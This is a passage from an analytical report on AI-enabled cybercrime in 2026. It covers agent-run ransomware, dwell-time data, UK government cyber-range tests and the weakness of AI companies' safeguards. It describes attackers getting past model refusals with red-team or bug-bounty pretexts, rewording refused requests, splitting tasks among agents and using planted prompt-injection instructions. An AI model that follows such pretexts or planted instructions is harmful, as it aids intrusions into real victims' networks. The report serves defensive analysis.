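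*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) challenges the cautious view more directly. It describes what Clark and his colleagues at the cloud security company Sysdig consider the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. The agent entered a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and searched the server for passwords. It then attacked a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

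Clark had no access to the model or its instructions, so his evidence comes from the attacker's behaviour, but there is far more of it than in the 3AM case. Sysdig captured over 600 pieces of code, many with comments explaining why the attacker had chosen a target or taken a step. When one login failed, the attacker produced a correct fix of several steps 31 seconds later. It also acted on ordinary written text that someone had planted on a target, in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. The planted text suggests that Sysdig was running the first server as a decoy. These details make it very likely that a model carried out most of the attack.

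"End to end" is still an overstatement. According to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Clark later clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, obtained the initial credentials and chosen the victim. Even so, the attack meets Sophos' definition of an AI-orchestrated attack. Brandefense (2026), another security company, notes that only Sysdig's team has reported the case and that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed it.

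The operation was poorly set up for extortion. The agent generated an encryption key but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example in developer documentation. It belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, but Clark can't tell whether the operator controlled it or the model reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

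GuidePoint and Recorded Future made their assessments before Sysdig published this case, and before the August reports on Aurora and the November report on 3AM. Models have now chosen and corrected commands inside real victims' networks in several operations, so "rudimentary" no longer describes the most advanced criminal use. The cautious view is still right about frequency. Investigators have published only a few such cases, people made the main decisions in all of them, and Sophos found no confirmed AI-orchestrated attack among its customers in the year to June 2026. Sophos expects criminals to catch up with what the models can already do, and its next yearly count should include the months in which the Aurora and 3AM evidence emerged.

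## Are victims being attacked faster?

Some parts of an attack have become faster, but nobody has shown that AI is the main reason. Sophos' weeks-to-days claim is about how long attackers take to build tools. Two other intervals matter more to victims: the time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack, and the time from a break-in to detection or damage. Any of the three can shrink while the others stay the same.

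### Three days from entry to detection

Sophos publishes dwell times in its yearly Active Adversary Report, which covers incidents its staff have investigated. The 2026 edition (Sophos, 2026) covers 661 cases from 70 countries, handled between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Median dwell time fell to three days. Once inside, attackers took 3.4 hours to reach the Active Directory server.

Sophos attributes the fall to both sides. Attackers moved faster and defenders reacted faster, especially where Sophos' analysts were already monitoring the customer's systems. The median alone can't separate these causes, because detection can happen in two ways. A defender may notice the intruder, or the intruder may reveal the attack, usually by leaving a ransom note. Dwell time ends with whichever comes first:

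dwell time = the smaller of A and D

Here A is the time the attacker needs before revealing the attack, and D is the time the defender would need to notice it. Suppose A is ten days and D is six, so the dwell time is six days. If the defender gets twice as fast, the dwell time falls to three days, and the defender notices the attack a week before the ransomware would have run. If the attacker instead needs only three days, the dwell time is also three days, but the victim's files are encrypted.

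Sophos also combines emergency investigations with cases from its monitoring service, where detection tends to be quicker. A larger share of monitored customers would therefore lower the median even if attackers and defenders had not changed.

Missing records could also make dwell times look shorter than they were. Sophos reports that the number of cases with logs missing because they weren't kept long enough doubled in a year. The main cause was firewalls that keep logs for only seven days by default, or sometimes only 24 hours. If an attacker came in through one of these firewalls three weeks before detection, investigators may find no trace of the first two weeks.

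The 3.4-hour figure measures attackers' speed more directly, though detection can also affect it. For example, if three attackers would need two, four and 12 hours to reach the server, the median is four hours. If defenders start removing every intruder after ten hours, only the first two attackers reach it, and the median falls to three hours even though no attacker moved faster.

AI could also save little time in this part of the attack, because the 3.4 hours taken to reach the server are only about 5% of a three-day intrusion. Larger savings would have to come from the later work that Aurora's attackers gave to their agents, such as finding backups.

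Attackers may spend some of the remaining time deliberately waiting. Sophos found that they launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. However, attacks launched at random times would have produced a fairly similar figure, because about 76% of the hours in a week fall outside a 40-hour working week.

Identity weaknesses, such as stolen or easily guessed passwords, were behind 67% of the incidents. Multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) was missing in 59% of cases. An attacker who can log in with a valid password doesn't need new malware to get in, so faster tool development makes little difference at that point.

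In the Active Adversary Report, Sophos found no evidence that AI had greatly changed attackers' behaviour, beyond making phishing and similar deception faster and more polished. However, the report's data end in October 2025, before the earliest known Aurora chats and the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which coordinated the STAC6994 agents. The report is therefore good evidence that AI had not transformed attacks by late 2025, but it can't confirm or refute what Sophos wrote in July 2026.

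### Mandiant's figures went the other way

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The figures, published in *M-Trends 2026*, come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations.

Mandiant (2026) links the rise in median dwell time to a subset of intruders who stayed hidden for longer, often in network-edge devices, such as VPN gateways, that EDR usually doesn't cover. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for cases involving North Koreans who had taken IT jobs at the victim company. Spies want to stay hidden for a long time, while ransomware groups usually want to be paid and move on, so a median that includes both can rise even as ransomware attacks get faster.

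Dwell time began falling well before today's AI agents existed. According to a news story reposted by Fixed Intel, Mandiant's median fell from 146 days in 2015 to ten days in 2023. Anyone who credits AI with a recent fall of a day or two has to explain why it isn't part of that longer decline.

The sharpest speed-up in Mandiant's data has an explanation that does not involve AI. Many ransomware groups get their access from other criminals who specialise in breaking in. The median time between the break-in and the handover to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's malware, or a connection for it, during the original infection.

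Kutscher reports that attackers are using AI, including inside victims' networks. One password-stealing program checked the victim's computer for AI command-line tools and used them to search for configuration files. But he writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", because most successful intrusions still came from basic human and system failures.

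### From disclosure to exploitation

A security update reveals that the old version of the software has a flaw. Attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw, then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Sometimes a researcher publishes a proof of concept, a working demonstration that attackers can copy. AI could plausibly speed up the comparison and the coding, so attacks that follow security updates are a natural place to look for its effects.

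This interval was already very short before 2026. Kutscher estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw was minus seven days in 2025, so exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The mean can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. For example, if they exploit one flaw five days after its patch, another two days after and a third 28 days before, the mean is minus seven. The estimate still shows that early exploitation is a serious problem, which faster patching can't fully solve because some attacks begin before a patch exists.

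Sophos supports its claim about shrinking exploitation times with two cases from 2026. Attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway product, within 24 hours of the release of a proof of concept (working attack code), and a flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure. The two times are not directly comparable because they are measured from different events.

The Ivanti flaw received the maximum severity score of ten, because an attacker could take full control of the system without logging in. The security company watchTowr published an analysis with proof-of-concept code on 10 June. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, called exploitation "trivial" and expected attacks to begin. An attacker could run or adapt watchTowr's code, so AI is not needed to explain the 24 hours.

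The number of real organisations hit is also uncertain. Cyber Daily's *Alert! Experts concerned over perfect 10 Ivanti Sentry vulnerability* (2026) reports that attackers installed backdoors, hidden ways to get back in, on exposed systems within days. But SecurityWeek's *Ivanti Sentry Exploitation Attempts Hitting Honeypots* reports Ivanti's view that the activity had appeared only on honeypots, decoy systems researchers set up to attract attackers. These reports could both be true if the compromised systems were decoys. Either way, attackers were trying to use the flaw almost immediately, though activity on decoys is poor evidence of harm to victims.

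LiteLLM is software that connects applications to language models from different companies. The attackers targeted databases containing the keys to those companies' services, so this case belongs in the half of Sophos' scheme that covers attacks on AI systems. Sophos does not say that the attackers used AI to find or exploit the flaw.

Neither case shows AI speeding up exploitation, yet Sophos writes in its recommendations that "AI-assisted exploitation is compressing the disclosure-to-exploitation window to hours". That may be happening, but to show it, Sophos would need a case in which investigators could see a model writing the exploit, or a comparison of exploitation times for attackers with and without AI.

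### What the American directive says about AI

Sophos also cites an order from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, tells civilian federal agencies how quickly to fix known flaws. Four questions determine the deadline:

- Is the affected system exposed to the internet?
- Have attackers already exploited the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploitation?
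- Would the attacker gain total control of the system?

If the answer to all four is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that only 1% of the flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait until its next system upgrade.

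In its announcement, CISA (2026) writes that AI "may further narrow" the time defenders have to react after a patch comes out. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) contains nearly the same sentence, also with "may". CISA was giving a reason to prepare and did not report a measurement. Sophos puts this more strongly, writing that CISA explicitly cited AI as "a factor narrowing the window" between disclosure and exploitation.

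CISA officials made a firmer claim, but about finding flaws rather than attacking victims. In a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, they wrote that AI was greatly increasing the pace at which researchers and attackers find new flaws. More flaws mean more work for defenders, even if attackers take as long as before to exploit each one.

The three-day limit wasn't yet in force at the time of the Ivanti case, which Sophos calls the directive's "first real-world test". Agencies had 180 days, until about 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. The case shows why CISA might want a short deadline, but it doesn't show whether agencies can meet one. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that he was "dubious" they could.

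Defenders have also been getting slower. The CISA officials cite Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in that catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. Whether attackers need 36 hours or a week makes little difference to an organisation that takes 43 days, because either way the attackers have more than a month to get in.

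### What the British tests measured

The strongest evidence that AI could make intrusions faster comes from simulations. In the conclusion of its July report, Sophos writes that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured a "roughly sixfold improvement in autonomous offensive capability over 18 months". Sophos does not explain what improved sixfold. AISI usually scores its simulated attacks by how many steps a model completes, so the figure probably means newer models completed about six times as many steps. A model that completes 12 steps instead of two gets much further, but it doesn't necessarily work faster.

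AISI runs these attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with no real victims. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the range as having about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack as having 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

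The network is an easy target because the model starts with access to it, no defenders are watching, and setting off alarms has no consequences. Even so, no model completed the range until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16, so the earlier Opus 4.5, the coordinator in the STAC6994 lab, was well short of reliably taking over even this weak network.

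AISI has a second measure, the length of the security tasks that models can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. With a limited budget, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks about 80% of the time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute estimates that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its previous estimate was eight months. The growth over any period is:

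growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

A doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 14-fold growth over 18 months. Sixfold growth over the same period corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months. Task length and completed steps are different measures, so both rates can be correct. Two models that AISI tested in spring 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the 4.7-month trend.

AISI then built harder ranges. The newest is Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The main results so far are:

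| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, which includes industrial systems | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
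| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is a much more serious test than The Last Ones. AISI built it with SpecterOps, whose blog the STAC6994 operator had copied for the agents, and did not plant an attack route for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Active Directory systems, automated endpoint protection and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The models had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network.

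They received this goal and no further guidance. They formed ideas about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those ideas, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It goes well beyond the published techniques that STAC6994 relied on.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, presumably in its fastest run. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure.

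### From a test range to a real victim

At first sight, 15.4 hours is alarming beside a median dwell time of three days. A model that worked at this speed in a real network could finish before the victim noticed anything. But several conditions of the test made the models' work easier:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- No person or AI was responding to alerts.
- One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
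- A mistake in the network's set-up let the models pose as machines that were already inside it.

Because of the last problem, the 15.4 hours leave out some of the work of breaking in. AISI had meant the models to compromise some outward-facing machines first. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

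The absence of defenders matters most for speed, because an attacker who can ignore alarms can try things as fast as the model generates them. In a monitored network, the same attempts could get the intruder removed within the hour, so the attacker may have to choose quieter and slower methods, as Aurora's operators told their agents to do. Nobody knows how much the 15.4-hour figure would change under those conditions, or whether the attack would succeed at all. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

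Other conditions probably made the test harder than real life. Zero Energy had none of the forgotten accounts and outdated machines that build up in a working company, and Haigh notes that it may be more secure than many real networks. AISI also gave the models no human help and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". According to Help Net Security, Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

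If criminals gain access to models this capable, victims may first see more attacks rather than faster ones. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs, and an attacker could start them all at once. Many would fail in real networks, but the attacker would no longer have to choose one victim and work on it for days. The number of victims could rise while dwell times stayed the same, and neither Sophos' median dwell time nor Mandiant's would reflect the increase.

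It also matters how soon criminals can run such models without an AI company's supervision. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in its security tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned against using this gap to predict when open-weight models would match the large jumps of that spring. Haigh nevertheless expects open-weight models comparable in ability to the two Astra models to appear during 2027.

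## Why did the AI companies' safeguards not stop this?

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for its tests. The STAC6994 operator used a commercial Claude model with its safeguards presumably on, and probably got past them by calling the lab a red-team project. Authorised red teams and criminals ask for much the same work, and a model cannot reliably distinguish them by the request alone. AI companies have responded with account bans, misuse detectors and identity checks. Nobody outside the companies can say how much these measures help, and a determined criminal can steal someone else's access or move to another model.

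### The red-team pretext

In its June post, Sophos judged it likely that the operator used red-team language to get around Claude's restrictions on developing malware. Sophos inferred this from how the files described the project. It has not published the operator's exchanges with Claude, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude refused anything, or whether it would have done the same work without a cover story. Pilling told Help Net Security that Sophos had been in touch with Anthropic about the case, but did not say what Anthropic did in response.

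The label was believable because honest testers use the same software and build tools to get past EDR. The legal difference is that the testers' client has agreed to the work, which a model can't verify from within the chat.

People with far more information than an AI model also have trouble telling legitimate security work from an attack. Sophos at first considered whether the lab belonged to a legitimate red team, according to SendTech Times, and changed its mind only after finding the logs that mentioned a ransom note. Claude may never have seen those logs. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, recovered records of people's requests to AI models from their computers. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* says it was difficult to tell whether some of these people were working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model.

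Splitting a project among several agents makes misuse harder for safeguards to detect. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus whose operators gave more than a dozen agents narrow jobs, so that no agent had the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. The narrow jobs in the STAC6994 lab may not have been meant to evade safeguards, but a request to rebuild a test machine or write up results contains almost nothing a safeguard could flag.

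Criminals had used the same excuse before. In an extortion campaign described in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025), the attacker claimed in standing instructions to Claude Code that the work was security testing under contract. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*, the Chinese state-sponsored group GTG-1002 told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm. GOLD OGRE's operators described their intrusions as authorised red-team work or diagnostic testing, according to Help Net Security. Aurora's attackers called the hacking a simulation in the chats that Gambit studied.

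### Nine Mexican government bodies

Pilling also mentioned attacks on the Mexican government, where the record of what the models refused is much fuller. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to attack nine public bodies. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and wrote a technical report, which the security company SOCRadar summarises in SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026). It lists these losses:

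| Body | What the attacker took or reached |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 305 servers |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records |
| Jalisco state | 50,000 patient records, records of 17,000 victims of domestic violence |
| National Electoral Institute | 13,800 voter card records |
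| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 accounts with readable passwords |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 bid records |
| Tamaulipas state | Its Active Directory |
| Mexico City health department | Its email server |

The largest figures are counts of records, not people. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, fewer than the number of taxpayer records. The attacker also built a service that used the tax authority's live data and could forge tax certificates.

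The tax authority and the electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Gambit's evidence comes from the attacker's own files, which can contain exaggerated claims, as the STAC6994 agents' reports of success did. But Dragos, an industrial security company, also describes the intrusion at the water utility as real.

The attacker opened a session on 27 December by claiming to take part in a legal bug bounty programme, in which organisations pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* adds that the attacker then supplied a hacking manual of more than 1,000 lines. SOCRadar says the attacker saved this material so that it would influence later sessions. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent. About 40 minutes after Claude first refused, the attacker was running code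 on a live government server.

ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* reports that Claude also objected to deleting logs and hiding traces of the work. An honest tester normally wants a record of the test, so these were among the few requests that did not fit the cover story. The attacker reworded them and carried on. The attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, and Claude Code generated roughly three quarters of the commands that ran remotely on the victims' systems. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an Anthropic representative said that Claude still refused some demands during the campaign. Those refusals may have slowed the attacker, but they did not prevent the thefts.

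OpenAI told the same publication that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's technical report, in which GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports on the tax authority's 305 servers. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI's models refused openly harmful requests but answered thousands of routine ones, such as describing a server's settings and listing the services running on it, which a system administrator might also ask for. Even so, OpenAI's statement gives a poor idea of how much its model helped.

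At the water utility, Claude identified a server that might lead to the systems controlling water and drainage. Its safeguards did not stop it from researching the product, listing likely passwords and trying them against the login page. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports no further evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. SOCRadar credits the utility's up-to-date software and careful password handling with limiting the damage elsewhere in its network.

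### What the AI companies have done

Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the Mexican attacker's accounts. Outsiders seem to have alerted both companies, since Anthropic acted after investigating Gambit's claims and OpenAI thanked Gambit for getting in touch. Bans that depend on such tips come late, and this campaign lasted about seven weeks.

Anthropic also finds misuse itself. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company banned accounts, used what it had learned to improve its detection, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. In one operation that resembles STAC6994, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then modify and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. The group did this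 with tools it was already using against victims, whereas the STAC6994 operator worked in a lab.

Some safeguards work during the conversation. Anthropic told Claims Journal in February that Claude Opus 4.6 included probes that can disrupt misuse. In AI research, a probe is usually a small detector that monitors a model's internal activity, so it may pick up signs of an attack that the user's wording hides. The coordinator in the STAC6994 lab ran on the older Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 had been out for months when Sophos found the lab. In that statement, Anthropic did not say whether the older model had similar probes. If it did not, criminals could avoid the probes by staying on an older model.

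Anthropic puts tighter limits on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, and says these safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber work. In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on either model. That is encouraging, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and some criminals may not have tried these models because cheaper ones already did what they needed.

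OpenAI has tried to separate defenders from other users through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which verifies the identity of security professionals and gives them models with fewer restrictions on security work. In May 2026, OpenAI gave verified defenders a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Sophos belongs to the programme, according to a Sophos post on SecuritySenses.

Much less is known about what Cursor does to prevent misuse. The STAC6994 operator and Aurora's attackers both reached Claude through Cursor, so it could probably see the requests and the accounts behind them. Neither Cursor nor its parent company, SpaceX, answered Reuters' questions about the Aurora attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Tel Aviv-based firm helps uncover Russian-speaking hackers' use of SpaceX's AI tool*.

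### How well do the safeguards work?

Measuring how well a safeguard works requires both the share of malicious requests it stops and the share of legitimate requests it blocks. Anthropic's case studies can't show the first, because they describe operations that the company caught.

Talos, which has the broadest outside evidence, found that most of the attackers got what they wanted without any sophisticated trick, often by simply claiming to have permission or to own the target. This was true across different companies' models. When safeguards did engage, it was often too late. For example, one person with little programming knowledge had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic, and the model raised strong objections only after it had delivered the basic tool. Its continued objections then made every later repair difficult.

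Other models in the same study did better. Some would not test a company's systems without proof of permission. One refused to run an exploit against a working website without written authorisation, but in other conversations with the same user it accepted a short claim of ownership. This inconsistency may be the most useful finding, since a criminal needs only one successful conversation. The study can't provide a success rate because Talos worked from recovered files, and anyone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little to find.

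Persistence can defeat even a fairly good filter. If a safeguard blocks a share b of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

chance of success = 1 − bⁿ

If a filter blocks 90% of attempts, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. If it blocks 99%, the chance is about 10% after ten tries and 63% after 100. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. Attackers improve their odds by learning from each refusal, but a company that notices a string of refusals can reduce those odds by closing the account. Anthropic's representative said that the Mexican attacker kept probing Claude until something worked, so monitoring for repeated refusals would have mattered a great deal.

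Companies could make their filters stricter, but the filters would then block more honest users. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for help with testing EDR, 200 of them from criminals. A filter that stops 90% of the criminal requests and 5% of the honest ones would block 180 criminal requests and 490 honest ones. In Sophos' OpenClaw test, refusals slowed down the red team's authorised work. Identity checks can reduce this problem. If verified professionals make 80% of the honest requests and can skip the filter, it blocks only 98 honest requests, and the company can filter everyone else more strictly.

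However, identity checks may not stop attackers who have legitimate credentials. One criminal in Anthropic's report, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. In another case, two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing students, and one had interned at a security company. Both the criminal and the former intern might have passed a check of professional background.

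The checks also fail if someone else is using the account. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen API keys, mixing the malicious requests with those of the keys' real owners. In such a case, a ban first affects a legitimate customer. Some groups also try to reach restricted models through AI companies' suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

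### Can criminals just use another model?

Critics can argue that safeguards only move the problem, because a criminal whom one company refuses can go to another, or to an open-weight model. In one example that Talos found, a Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in small applications that run inside Telegram. The model resisted, so the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the attacker's agent then copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

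Open-weight models are also good enough for much of this work. Sophos writes in the July report that companies can now delegate engineering tasks to them, and criminals presumably can too. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, an open-weight equivalent of Opus 4.5 would have appeared between about March and June 2026. When Sophos found the lab in May, the operator may already have had an adequate substitute or been weeks from getting one.

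Criminals behave as if some models are better than others. Anthropic describes a market in stolen keys and accounts, where brokers and resellers offer cheap access to leading models. A Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of getting access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. People probably wouldn't go to this trouble if a free model worked as well for them. Some buyers may overrate the difference, though. One group sold what it called discounted Claude access but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model.

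A criminal who switches to an open-weight model must pay for computers to run it and may get worse results. The switch also leaves investigators without a provider's logs, so a safeguard that drives criminals away may prevent some attacks but make others harder to detect.

GOLD OGRE used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first and later added other companies' models. Sophos says this shift may reflect the group's move from building tools to breaking into networks, rather than safeguards driving it away. A group might want a faster or cheaper model for that work, regardless of the model's safeguards.

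The Aurora chats complicate both explanations because the agent in those live intrusions ran on Claude Sonnet, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic's safeguards had therefore not stopped the group from using Claude for break-ins, and the group did not need another supplier to begin. A later ban, a run of refusals or a lower price could still have prompted the change. Cursor also offers models from several companies in one program, so trying another takes little effort and may not mean much. There is also no sign that the group stopped using Claude, since Sophos says only that it introduced other models. Logs showing that the operators gave another model a task Claude had refused would be good evidence that safeguards drove the switch, but Sophos has not published any.

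## What should organisations change, including in their own use of AI?

Because AI companies' safeguards don't reliably stop attackers, organisations have to protect themselves. Most of this is ordinary security work, done faster and on more machines. The main new task is to find out which AI tools hold keys to company systems and remove any access they don't need.

### How an AI tool can let an attacker in

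The July report's other main claim is that companies' own AI tools have become targets. An AI assistant is more useful when it can read a company's email, customer records or code, so staff give it access. The assistant, or the supplier that runs it, often holds that access as an OAuth token, which an attacker can steal and use without tricking the AI.

Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected by a theft from Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites (The Hacker News, 2025). Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. The Record reports that an attacker had access to a GitHub account belonging to Drift's owner, Salesloft, from March to June 2025, got into Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' OAuth tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets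 Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys that might open other systems. The attacker did not need a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens carried permissions that customers had already granted.

At Vercel, which hosts websites, the attacker got in through an AI app that one employee had signed up for with a work Google account. The employee had granted the app "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings apparently permitted. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in February 2026 password-stealing malware infected an employee of the app's maker, Context.ai, who had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Someone later stole OAuth tokens from Context.ai and used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026)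 reports that the attacker went from the employee's Google account to their Vercel account and then to internal systems, where the attacker read some customers' stored settings. Such settings often contain passwords and keys. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so a list of Vercel's suppliers would not have included the app.

Nx Console is an extension for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, and for related editors such as Cursor. *Postmortem*, Hsu's account for the Nx team, traces the attack on Nx Console to 11 May 2026, when a contributor installed a poisoned software package. Malware in the package stole the contributor's GitHub token and used it within 74 seconds. On 18 May, the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console in the contributor's name. It searched each computer it ran on for keys to cloud services, code repositories and password managers.

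A maintainer learned of the release from a routine email and withdrew it from Microsoft's marketplace about 17 minutes after it appeared. It stayed on a second marketplace for 36 minutes. Many editors install updates automatically, so that was long enough to do serious harm. Microsoft counted 28 installations, while Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. One installation can produce several activations, and Microsoft's count may leave out updates.

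One infected computer belonged to a GitHub employee. The attacker claimed to have copied about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories, and GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) calls that number "directionally consistent" with its findings. GitHub found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' own repositories, though some of the internal repositories contained extracts from support conversations.

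None of these attackers had to deceive an AI model. Any sales app connected to Salesforce could have exposed its data as Drift did, and Nx Console is mainly a tool for managing code. Sophos lists Anthropic API keys among the things the Nx Console malware stole. Hsu's list does not name them, though it includes the configuration files where developers often keep them. The three cases are therefore strong evidence that stolen access is dangerous, but weaker evidence of a danger specific to AI. AI still makes the problem worse, because staff are connecting many new AI tools at once. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told The Hacker News that these tools often come from young companies without mature security and ask for very broad permissions.

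Some attacks do deceive the model. In a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE, which Sophos describes in the July report, attackers published at least 19 packages with names resembling real developer tools. The packages contained hidden instructions that made AI assistants collect login keys and send them to the attackers. In this method, called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

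Most of the statistics Sophos uses to show growing exposure come from other companies, and they do not count attacks. BeyondTrust's 466.7% is the one-year rise in active AI agents, based on data from its own identity-security product. It is hard to interpret without a starting number, because a business that went from three agents to 17 would show the same rise as one that went from 3,000 to 17,000. Zscaler's 410 million is the number of times ChatGPT use broke a company's data-handling rules, not the number of leaks. In a survey by Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders, 71% of large enterprises had AI agents with access to core systems, but only 16% governed that access effectively. That gap is worrying, though it depends on respondents' own judgement. BeyondTrust, Zscaler and Saviynt all sell products for the problems they measured.

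### The basic defences

In its June post on STAC6994, Sophos recommends prompt patching, multifactor authentication, passkeys and wide EDR coverage. In July, it added an inventory of AI tools. Each defence interrupts a different part of an attack:

| Defence | What it interrupts | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast patching | Entry through a known software flaw | A stolen password, or a flaw with no patch yet |
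| Multifactor authentication and passkeys | Logging in with a stolen password | A stolen OAuth token |
| EDR on every computer | Post-exploitation, such as stealing passwords and spreading | Theft from an online service such as Salesforce |
| Inventory of AI tools and their permissions | Use of a forgotten or overly broad token | Misuse of access that a tool really needs |

A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device. The key works only with the real website, so a fake login page can't capture it. Multifactor authentication and passkeys protect the login, but they do much less against a stolen OAuth token, which an online service issues after the user has logged in and approved the connection.

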